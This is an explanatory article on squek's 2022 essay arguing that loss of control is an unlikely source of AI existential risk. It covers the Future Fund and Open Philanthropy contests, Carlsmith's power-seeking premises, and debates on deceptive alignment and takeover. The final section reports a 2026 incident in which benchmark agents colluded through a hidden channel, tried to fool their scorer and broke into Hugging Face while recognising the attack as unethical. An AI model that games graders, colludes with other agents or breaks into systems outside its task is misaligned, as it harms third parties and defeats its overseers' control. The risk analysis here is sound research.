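# squek's argument that loss of control is an unlikely source of existential risk from AI

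## The 2022 prize and the question it asked

In November 2022 squek, a pseudonymous author, posted the essay "Loss of control of AI is not a likely source of AI x-risk" on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. By 2022 many people in the movement considered advanced AI one of the largest dangers to humanity.

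X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, as would a permanent dystopia. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Writers on the subject usually trace it to misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended. A misaligned system may be an expensive failure, but its operators have not lost control of it if they can still switch it off. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that does what they ask. If a ruler used obedient AI systems to hold power forever, that would be an existential catastrophe without misalignment.

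In 2022, loss of control was mostly a concern of researchers and a few philanthropists, and one charity was offering a lot of money for arguments about it. The term has since entered law and policy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, list California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the frameworks that address loss of control.

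### The Future Fund prize

The charity was the Future Fund, an arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed by the exchange and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. AI was one of its main interests. The fund announced its AI Worldview Prize on 23 September 2022, according to the EA Forum. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined hard enough. He said the subject might be "a misguided sideshow" or might deserve even more of the fund's attention, and that learning either would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

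The announcement named two dangers. One was loss of control, in which AI systems acquire undesirable objectives, pursue power in ways nobody intended, and leave humans with little or no influence over the future. The other was concentration of power, in which people with a lead in AI gain enormous influence and misuse it, causing lasting damage. Of the two dangers, only loss of control had a probability and a prize attached. The other two questions in the competition were about when AGI would arrive.

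| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

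Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The fund asked entrants to imagine a world where computer programs can do any job a person can, including a manager's, for $25 an hour or less. AI that transformed the world as profoundly in some other way would also count.

The 15% is a conditional probability, which applies only if AGI arrives by 2070. Beckstead described all the figures as fair betting odds and said they were his own more than the whole fund's. He labeled the first row "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI)", which does not distinguish misalignment from loss of control.

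Taken literally, squek's title is consistent with that row, because an event with a 15% chance is unlikely. But a 15% chance of losing most of the future is still reason enough to spend heavily on preventing it. A sceptic who wanted to change how the fund spent its money had to argue for roughly 7% or less.

The fund planned to judge the entries itself, with a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events) as a check. It also offered awards of $15,000 to $200,000 for work that informed its thinking without shifting its numbers by as much. In the comments on Beckstead's announcement, one reader found it odd to stake so much on changing a single person's views. Another noticed that the fund did not promise to read every entry, and expected it to miss good work by unknown authors. At least two complained that they could not tell which beliefs the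 fund's conclusions depended on.

### The collapse of the fund, and a second contest

The prize was due to stay open until 23 December 2022, but it lasted just under seven weeks. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to pay them. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, as the *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022) recorded. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the fund's staff had resigned on Thursday 10 November. Five people, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the resignation letter. Beckstead later added a personal note to the prize announcement warning contestants that the fund was now very unlikely to pay.

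squek's essay belongs to the same week. The EA Forum (2022) lists it at 5:48 UTC on 9 November, about twelve hours after another member had posted under the title "FTX.com has probably collapsed". The prize was formally still open, though it is uncertain whether squek entered the essay for it.

On 21 November Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, said it would hold its own competition. Open Philanthropy (2022) did not want people's work on their entries to go to waste, but it called its plan "a new contest, not a continuation", with less money, different judges and different conditions for winning. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched it on 10 March 2023 in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

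The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, announced in 2022, is easy to confuse with Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. The prize ended when the Future Fund collapsed. Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 submissions. It paid out $225,000 for six winning entries, and squek is not among the recipients listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

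The second contest dropped the thresholds but kept the Future Fund's question about loss of control almost word for word: given AGI by 2070, how probable is an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system? Open Philanthropy (2023) gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved. Before the judges read any entries, their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. In the comments, an organiser clarified that entrants could consider only recognisable catastrophes, such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, and that they could write about humanity losing control to a population of AGI systems as well as to a single one.

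Open Philanthropy's contest accepted work first published between 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, and 31 May 2023, so anyone whose entry had been left without a contest could submit it again. squek's essay was first published in that period. Posting an essay on the forum was not enough to enter it, however, because the *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) required a completed entry form.

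### The argument a sceptic had to answer

When a reader asked what beliefs lay behind the 15%, the organisers pointed to the work of Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's probabilities were "pretty reasonable", though perhaps somewhat low in total, and expected to change his mind if someone showed that they should be much higher or lower. Carlsmith's argument was therefore the obvious target for an entry on loss of control.

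*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation has a reason to acquire money, computing resources and freedom from interference, even if it hates no one, because these help it reach its objectives, whatever they are. If its objectives differ from the ones its makers intended, people will want to correct it, and it then has a reason to resist, unlike other sources of harm such as a leaking reactor.

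Carlsmith breaks the path from there to catastrophe into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The total is the product of the six probabilities. The last column of the table leaves out the first premise, which is about timing.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Without the timing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
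| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks which bring power, that makes plans, and that understands what power over people would do for those plans | 65% | 65% | – |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% | 32% |
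| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

Carlsmith's estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which he rounds to 5%. The fund's 15% already assumes that AGI exists by 2070, so the fairer comparison is the product for his last five premises: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079. That is about half the fund's figure and just above the 7% at which the fund would have paid $500,000.

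Carlsmith's question matches the fund's only roughly. His first premise requires only that the systems be possible and affordable, whereas the fund's condition was that somebody has developed AGI. If AGI in the fund's sense also guaranteed his second premise, the probabilities of the remaining four would multiply to 9.9%. Carlsmith also counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, while the fund set a deadline for AGI but not for any catastrophe that followed. Both differences suggest that Carlsmith's figures, applied to the fund's exact question, would give a probability somewhat above 7.9%.

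Carlsmith also revised his estimate in a note of May 2022, four months before the prize. He put the total above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. If the timing premise stayed at 65%, a total of 10% implies a risk of a little over 15% once AI of this kind is feasible, which is almost exactly the number the fund published.

Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt the paper's premises as well as to believe them, and these supply much of the material for a sceptical reply. Against the second premise, groups of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work that people expect to need a planning agent. Against the third, training that selects hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and a system that fakes good behaviour until its release would need fairly specific motives and have to escape notice. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning before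 any that cost a trillion dollars, and thinks companies and governments would have strong reasons to act on them. The fifth premise goes from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human power, which is a very large step. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a disaster on that scale, though terrible, might bring product recalls, new laws or international bans.

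Doubt about one premise is enough to change the answer. A sceptic might accept every figure except the third, thinking that engineers will find unwanted power-seeking fairly easy to prevent and that the 40% should therefore be 10%. Carlsmith's total would then drop from 5.1% to 1.3%. Without the timing premise, it would drop from 7.9% to 2.0%, which is below the 3% threshold for the fund's $1.5 million prize. Cutting Beckstead's 15% by the same proportion would leave 3.75%, low enough for the smaller prize but not the larger.

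Pessimists had a harder job within this framework because they needed to raise the probabilities of several premises together. Even certainty about the third premise, with the others unchanged, raises the conditional figure only to 19.8%, well short of the 35% that would have won them $500,000.

Carlsmith recognises that this asymmetry is also a reason to be wary of the method. Anyone who judges the fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage that nobody managed to prevent. Such a world is probably coping badly in general, but people can easily forget this and judge the premise as if it stood alone. People also hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so every extra step in an argument tends to lower the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if people built the systems out of scientific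 curiosity, without a strong incentive. For that reason Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

The numbers are also unstable. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether he used low or high guesses for each premise. These estimates exclude misuse, the cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. The Future Fund likewise named concentration of power as a danger but didn't estimate its probability.

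## The essay's argument and the comments on it

squek posted the essay first on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many members with the EA Forum. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) dates it to the evening of 7 November 2022, a day and a half before the copy on the EA Forum, and gives a reading time of five minutes. That was about a day before somebody on the EA Forum announced that FTX had probably collapsed, so squek could still have hoped for a prize.

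squek almost certainly did enter the essay for the Future Fund's prize. The fund asked entrants to publish on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the AI Alignment Forum and to attach the prize's tag, and LessWrong's history of the tag shows that squek attached it. (Authors did not always do this themselves: another member tagged one of David Johnston's essays.) The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) leaves squek's essay out, but one tagged copy was enough. The essay is also missing from the tag history in the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). That is weak evidence that squek stayed out of the second contest, since people entered it by filling in a form.

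On LessWrong the essay scored −6 and drew no comments. A score is the sum of votes for and against a post, with established members' votes counting for more, so a handful of people could have produced that result. Of the 43 posts under the prize's tag, 17 have negative scores, and 13 of those are lower than squek's. The highest score, 371, went to Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", so hostility to sceptics does not explain the pattern very well. However, Dibbu Dibbu's entry, "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI) is small", scored −18 and also drew no comments. The votes alone are not enough to establish whether squek's readers objected to the conclusion, the reasoning or the writing.

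These lists include the essay's title but not its text, so the discussion below examines only the claim in the title, not squek's reasons for it.

### What the title commits squek to

The title of squek's argument gives no number, and "not likely" fits both the fund's own 15% and a figure low enough to win a prize. The title also omits the fund's condition that AGI arrives by 2070. Doubts about whether AGI is coming could therefore make the title true without supporting a lower conditional probability, so an argument aimed at the fund's 15% has to assume that AGI has arrived. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 50% chance that loss of control will ruin humanity's future. This forecaster would put the chance of both at 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, and could agree that loss of control is not a likely source of catastrophe. But their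 answer to the fund's question would be 50%, well above the 35% at which the fund would have paid for a pessimistic argument.

Because of the word "source", the title could mean either that loss of control has a low probability or that it makes up a small share of the total danger from AI. The table shows how much these can differ. It starts from the fund's 15% probability for loss of control, and every other number is invented. All the figures assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and that at most one catastrophe occurs, so the probabilities can be added.

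| View | Loss of control | Other catastrophes from AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Loss of control is less likely | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Loss of control is less likely, but misuse is more likely | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| AI is fairly safe in every respect | 3% | 1% | 4% |

An argument that persuaded the fund to lower its figure for loss of control to 5% would have won $500,000, whatever it implied about misuse. In the third row, the total risk has not changed. That combination is plausible because AI systems that reliably obey their operators are also better tools for an operator who wants to seize power. The fund would then have had good reason to move money from alignment research to preventing concentration of power, but no reason to worry less about AI. In the last row, loss of control accounts for three-quarters of the total risk, so it is the most likely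 source of an AI catastrophe even though, at 3%, it is very unlikely to cause one.

Loss of control can also look improbable because another catastrophe is likely to happen first. The pseudonymous entrant yieldthought argued in *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (2022) that people will be able to order AI systems to do terrible harm well before the systems do it on their own, so the fund's 15% makes sense only if one assumes that humanity survives the earlier danger. If, to use invented numbers again, misuse destroys humanity's future in half of the cases where AGI arrives, and loss of control does so in 14% of the rest, then loss of control accounts for 7% of all the cases, which is the fund's lower threshold, and the total risk is 57%. Someone with these beliefs could have won a prize for arguing that loss of control was unlikely while thinking AI far more dangerous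 than the fund did.

The title is also more modest because it concerns only existential risk. An AI system could escape its operators, do a trillion dollars of damage and resist shutdown for weeks, and this would not contradict squek's claim as long as humanity eventually recovered. Carlsmith's fourth premise, about damage on that scale, can therefore be true without making the title false.

Any of the other premises could still fail, and which one fails makes a practical difference. If developers find it easy to build AI systems that don't seek power, Carlsmith's third premise is wrong and a funder can spend less on alignment research. If power-seeking systems do get loose but people reliably stop them, the fifth premise is the weak one, and the low risk depends on people noticing the trouble early and being able to shut the systems down. A funder who accepted that argument might want to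 spend more on monitoring and emergency response, while still agreeing with squek that loss of control is an unlikely source of existential risk.

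## Other entries that argued for a low risk

Other sceptics used quite different arguments to reach low estimates in 2022 and 2023. Two worked on the probabilities directly and said little about how AI systems behave. Others argued that a particular kind of failure or system is less dangerous than people fear, which lowers the total risk only by reducing that kind's share of it.

### Counting rival catastrophes

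Dibbu Dibbu's entry, "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI) is small", has a conclusion close to squek's title. Dibbu thought that people who worry about AI had watched too many films and had forgotten how many other ways the world could end. Dibbu lists 29 of them, including nuclear war, an asteroid, hostile aliens and bulletproof dinosaurs, and uses their number to set an upper limit on the risk from misaligned AGI.

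Dibbu gives humanity a 30% chance of escaping every existential catastrophe, which leaves a 70% chance that one occurs. Dibbu assigns half of that to causes nobody has thought of and the other 35% to misaligned AGI and 29 other causes. Dibbu then assumes that nobody can be more than 80% sure that misaligned AGI is more likely than any given one of the 29. Each therefore has a 20% chance of being at least as likely as misaligned AGI, and on average 29 × 0.20 = 5.8 of them are. (The post has 0.80 in this calculation, which would give 23.2.) Misaligned AGI can then account for at most 1/6.8 of the 35%, or about 5.1%, which is low enough for the fund's $500,000 prize.

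The ceiling depends almost entirely on the 20% chance that each rival is at least as likely as misaligned AGI. If that were certain for all 29 rivals, the ceiling would fall to 1.2%. If each had only a 2% chance, it would rise to 22%. The 20% is hard to believe for much of the list, including dinosaurs and the Sun, which has billions of years left. Dibbu also counts viruses, bacteria and fungi as three rivals. Somebody who split misaligned AI into 29 scenarios could use the same method to show that everything else was improbable.

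Even if the 20% figure were right for every rival, the ceiling wouldn't follow. Dibbu treats the 29 comparisons as independent, but they all depend on how dangerous AGI is, which is unknown. Suppose there is an 80% chance that misaligned AGI is likelier than every rival and a 20% chance that it is likelier than none. The average number of rivals at least as likely as misaligned AGI is still 5.8, but the ceiling becomes 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 1.2%, or about 28%.

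Dibbu's entry allows a 70% chance of catastrophe, but it treats loss of control as only a small part of the danger. In one of its examples, a robot in a biological laboratory swerves to avoid a toddler and breaks a vial of "super-smallpox". Dibbu does not count this as loss of control, because the robot followed its safety rules.

### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, made a more careful statistical argument. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question and asked 42 people in the AI risk community for their probabilities. Bates's summary figures for the six questions multiplied to 18.7%, close to the fund's 15%.

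Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates summarised the results with a single figure of 1.6%.

Many results are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is only 1.3%. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. They found that the expected number of civilisations could be large even with a good chance that there were none.

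The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, an average that gives a lot of weight to probabilities close to 0% or 100%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, a reader called Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but not on the prize, objected that nobody should bet on such a number. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of paying out. The chance of winning is the ordinary average, 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is a good one. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead the gambler to turn it down. The fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds, and the ordinary average of Bates's simulations was 9.65%, which is lower than 15% but not low enough for a prize.

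I think Ross was right, and a second reader's sum makes the problem plain.

Simulations with a risk above 35% made up 7.6% of the total. These alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%. The simulations draw each answer independently, so the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages for the six questions. Those averages must therefore multiply to about 9.65%. The 18.7% is higher because Bates had also summarised the answers to each question with a geometric mean of odds. Spreading the answers out around the same ordinary averages does not lower the betting odds.

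Bates agreed that whether the essay should change the fund's figure depended on the choice of average, but cared more about the spread of results. In the comments, Bates compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if someone named Smith did the wiring and 1% if anyone else did. The sensible next step is to find out who did the wiring. The comparison is a good reason to pay for research into whether the risk from AI is high or low, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

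The method also fails when the premises depend on one another, as the essay acknowledges. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always true or false together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a different model, in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears. Another reader of Bates's essay thought that a survey would worsen the biases Carlsmith had warned about, because many respondents would avoid high probabilities or forget to assume the earlier steps.

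By Bates's averages, survey respondents gave a 57% chance that AI with the power to do great damage would permanently disempower humanity. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave 76%, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. Both groups expected alignment to be hard, but the non-experts were more confident that people could contain a system that misbehaved.

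### Deceptive alignment

An AI model is deceptively aligned if it has a goal its developers did not intend, understands that it is in training, and cooperates so that it can pursue that goal once oversight weakens. Good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence that such a model is safe. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment is very unlikely to arise by accident if developers build transformative AI with roughly the methods of 2023.

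Wheaton's argument is about the order in which a model acquires four properties. It must have goals about the outside world, and those goals must extend well beyond the current training episode. It must also understand what its developers are training it to do, and know that its current behaviour affects how training will change it.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of a huge amount of text. The process scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward the model for doing worse on one word to gain something later. It also changes the model in small steps, each of which has to help immediately. Deception is worthwhile only for a model that has both long-term goals and awareness of its training, so a slight increase in one doesn't help without the other. Wheaton concludes that neither long-term goals nor this awareness is likely to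 develop during pre-training.

Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions within ethical limits. By this point it has learned from text what instructions and ethics are, and the easiest adjustment is to make those concepts its goal. The concepts may be flawed, but a model that pursues its own mistaken idea of what the developers want has no reason to deceive them, and further training will correct the idea. A model that wanted to make paperclips, and separately understood what its developers wanted, could start deceiving them at once. Wheaton thinks a model is unlikely to acquire such a goal first, because very long-term goals are hard to train and developers will start with short tasks.

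Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception is the default outcome and the source of most existential risk from AI. A deceptive model and a reliably aligned one behave identically in training, so rewarding good behaviour cannot favour the aligned one. The result then depends on which kind training finds more easily, and Hubinger thinks it is the deceptive kind. Wheaton would reply that training can still correct a model before it becomes capable of deception. They therefore disagree about whether the model has the right goal by then. This disagreement leads the sceptic in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* to give a probability of 0.1% to 1%, and the advocate to give 40%.

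Wheaton's 1% is a judgement about one route to catastrophe, and the essay sets aside others, such as a model pursuing reward directly and learning to manipulate the people who provide it. How much the argument should lower the fund's 15% depends on how much of that figure came from deceptive alignment. If deceptive alignment accounted for ten percentage points, removing nearly all of them would leave about 5%, low enough for the smaller prize. If it accounted for five, about 10% would remain, and the fund would have paid nothing.

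### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, developers train a system to do what a person would do in the same situation, instead of rewarding it for achieving as much as possible. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and this outcome becomes less likely the better the training works.

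They then rebut six arguments for the opposite view, including the argument from deceptive alignment. In most of the six, some process inside the imitator takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own purposes.

A commenter called Matthew agreed with their conclusion but not their reasoning. Matthew argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, so the lack of examples is little evidence of what people would do with the chance. Another reader answered that wealth and power have diminishing returns, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take great risks for $10 trillion. Matthew would still be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' broad consent, if they could get and keep it. Matthew expects imitators to be safe mainly because they won't be powerful enough to take over.

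That is a weaker kind of safety, since developers who want more capable systems have a reason to go beyond imitation. The argument also covers only extinction, while existential risk includes permanent tyranny, which a faithful imitation of a human might well want to impose. Cohen and Hutter give no probability. They contrast imitators with agents that developers train by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term and be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious extinction risk and want regulators to restrict.

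### Gaps in the basic case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is much broader in scope. Katja Grace published it on 31 August 2022, more than three weeks before the fund announced its prize. She divides the usual case for doom into three claims and looks for gaps in each. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that those goals will be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and that such systems will be able to take control of the future.

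The first claim conflates two senses of having a goal. A system that always does whatever best serves its objective has a reason to seize every resource it can. But a system can also work towards an objective as most employees do, without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. Businesses may well prefer the second kind, because the first is hard to direct safely.

Against the second claim, Grace argues that an AI system's values could differ a little from a person's without disaster, just as people's values differ from one another's. Some writers think human values are fragile because leaving out one component, such as a dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace compares this to forgetting the nose when drawing a face, which a child might do but AI systems that learn from many faces almost never do.

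squek argues that loss of control is an unlikely source of existential risk from AI. Humans owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation, so one system somewhat cleverer than a person would not have the power of a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. squek adds that taking over the world is a very inefficient way to achieve most goals.

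Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that many of the gaps close if the argument is about where AI development is heading rather than the first systems to surpass humans. People will keep building more capable systems because they want difficult things, such as an end to all disease. A system that can reliably do what all of humanity cannot must find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. One reader objected that humanity's defences would improve too, partly with other AI systems' help. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than an ancient one but still can't conquer the world alone. Whether that comparison holds depends largely on whether AI systems would side with each other against people.

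Grace's essay finds many holes in the argument for catastrophe but gives no overall probability. In a talk the following year, *Will AI end everything?* (2023), Grace put the chance that bad AI agents take control of the future at 18%, and the total chance of doom at 19%. Both are higher than Beckstead's 15%, although the questions differ slightly.

### The results of the second contest

Wheaton, Cohen and Bates all won prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest, whose results Schukraft announced on 29 September 2023. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden leap in AI abilities that outpaces alignment. Wheaton received $37,500, as did Zach Freitas-Groff, who used comparable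 classes of events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover. Cohen and Bates received $25,000 each. Cohen's prize was for a version of the imitation essay written before Hutter joined as co-author.

Schukraft wrote that the judges found some arguments in the winning entries much more convincing than others, and that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, an organiser replied that the entries had not changed the judges' views very much. The winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to those views.

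The prizes didn't follow forum votes either. In an April 2026 copy of the EA Forum's page for the contest, Wheaton's essay has 54 points and 26 comments. Geoffrey Miller's essay on a moral backlash against AI has 145 points, and Ted Sanders's case that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely has 98 points and 92 comments. Neither won. squek's score of −6 is from LessWrong, where different people vote, so it isn't directly comparable.

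Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Schukraft, the tournament's results were the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI, better than anything the contest had produced. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The institute then studied why informed people disagree so much about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts from both sides.

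## Whether later events support the claim

The 2022 and 2023 contest entrants mostly argued about AI systems that nobody had built. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' computers without anyone asking them to, so part of what the entrants disputed can now be observed.

Loss of control can ruin humanity's future only if AI systems act against their developers' intentions, people fail to stop them, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Each of these can happen without the next. Carlsmith's later premises cover much the same steps.

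### Two arguments from 2025

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, argued in a 2025 talk that the debate about "rogue" AI distracts people from a more basic danger, which is the power a superintelligent AI would give to whoever uses it, whether or not the AI escapes control. He assumes that such an AI outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task and can act in the physical world.

Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI for help with a deadly virus. Developers can train the AI to refuse, but Nielsen expects armies and some open-source groups to want systems without such safeguards. Removing the safeguards may also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan with more than 10,000 recruits, made nerve gas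 in the 1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse.

The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies deal with new dangers as they come up, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer, and that they would have AI to help them. He accepts this will work well in the short term but doubts it will last. If some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity, AI that speeds up science makes it more likely that somebody will find it. He therefore thinks much alignment research hastens the danger by making AI more useful, without making the world less vulnerable.

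Nielsen's argument is compatible with the claim in squek's title. It adds to the possible catastrophes other than loss of control, as yieldthought's entry did in 2022, but gives no reason to think loss of control itself is more or less likely.

A LessWrong author supported the claim more directly in the same year. Loss of control had been the author's main fear, but the author found agents built from language models less threatening than the AI systems in older scenarios. The agents' intelligence seemed to level off at about that of a clever human, so they were unlikely to invent a decisive weapon. To improve themselves, they would need new training runs lasting weeks or months, probably with people's consent. The author also said that AI companies had stopped planning for a well-meaning AI to take over and were trying to build models that wouldn't take over.

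A commenter objected that the author could always classify a more dangerous future agent as something other than a language model. The commenter also said the models' abilities were uneven, since they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but handled long texts worse than people do. The author agreed about the unevenness but doubted that the whole range of abilities would rise high enough for a takeover. A ceiling at human level looks much harder to defend at the end of 2026. Even in 2025 the author was only partly reassured, and now feared a future kind of AI that might work more like a brain.

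### Degrees of loss of control

Neither argument distinguishes incidents that people can contain from those they can't. Stix and colleagues proposed a scale based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control does permanent harm of the most severe kind, such as human extinction.

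Of the three, only strict loss of control is the kind of event that squek calls unlikely in the title. The scale also omits an important case, in which people survive but lose their power. Stix and colleagues excluded this case as too uncertain, but the Future Fund's question covered it.

Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but they expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something sets it off. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction in a well-aligned system could do that. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. The fund set no deadline for a catastrophe that followed AGI, so a 1% chance of strict loss of control every year would add up to about 63% over a century.

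### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way.

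OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate through a shared internal system. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out the correct answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.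 As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the agents could have just submitted their answers.

The agents cooperated so much that a limit on each one's intelligence offers little reassurance. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that helped the group. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the same milestones. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* mentioned an agent that had refused to take part.

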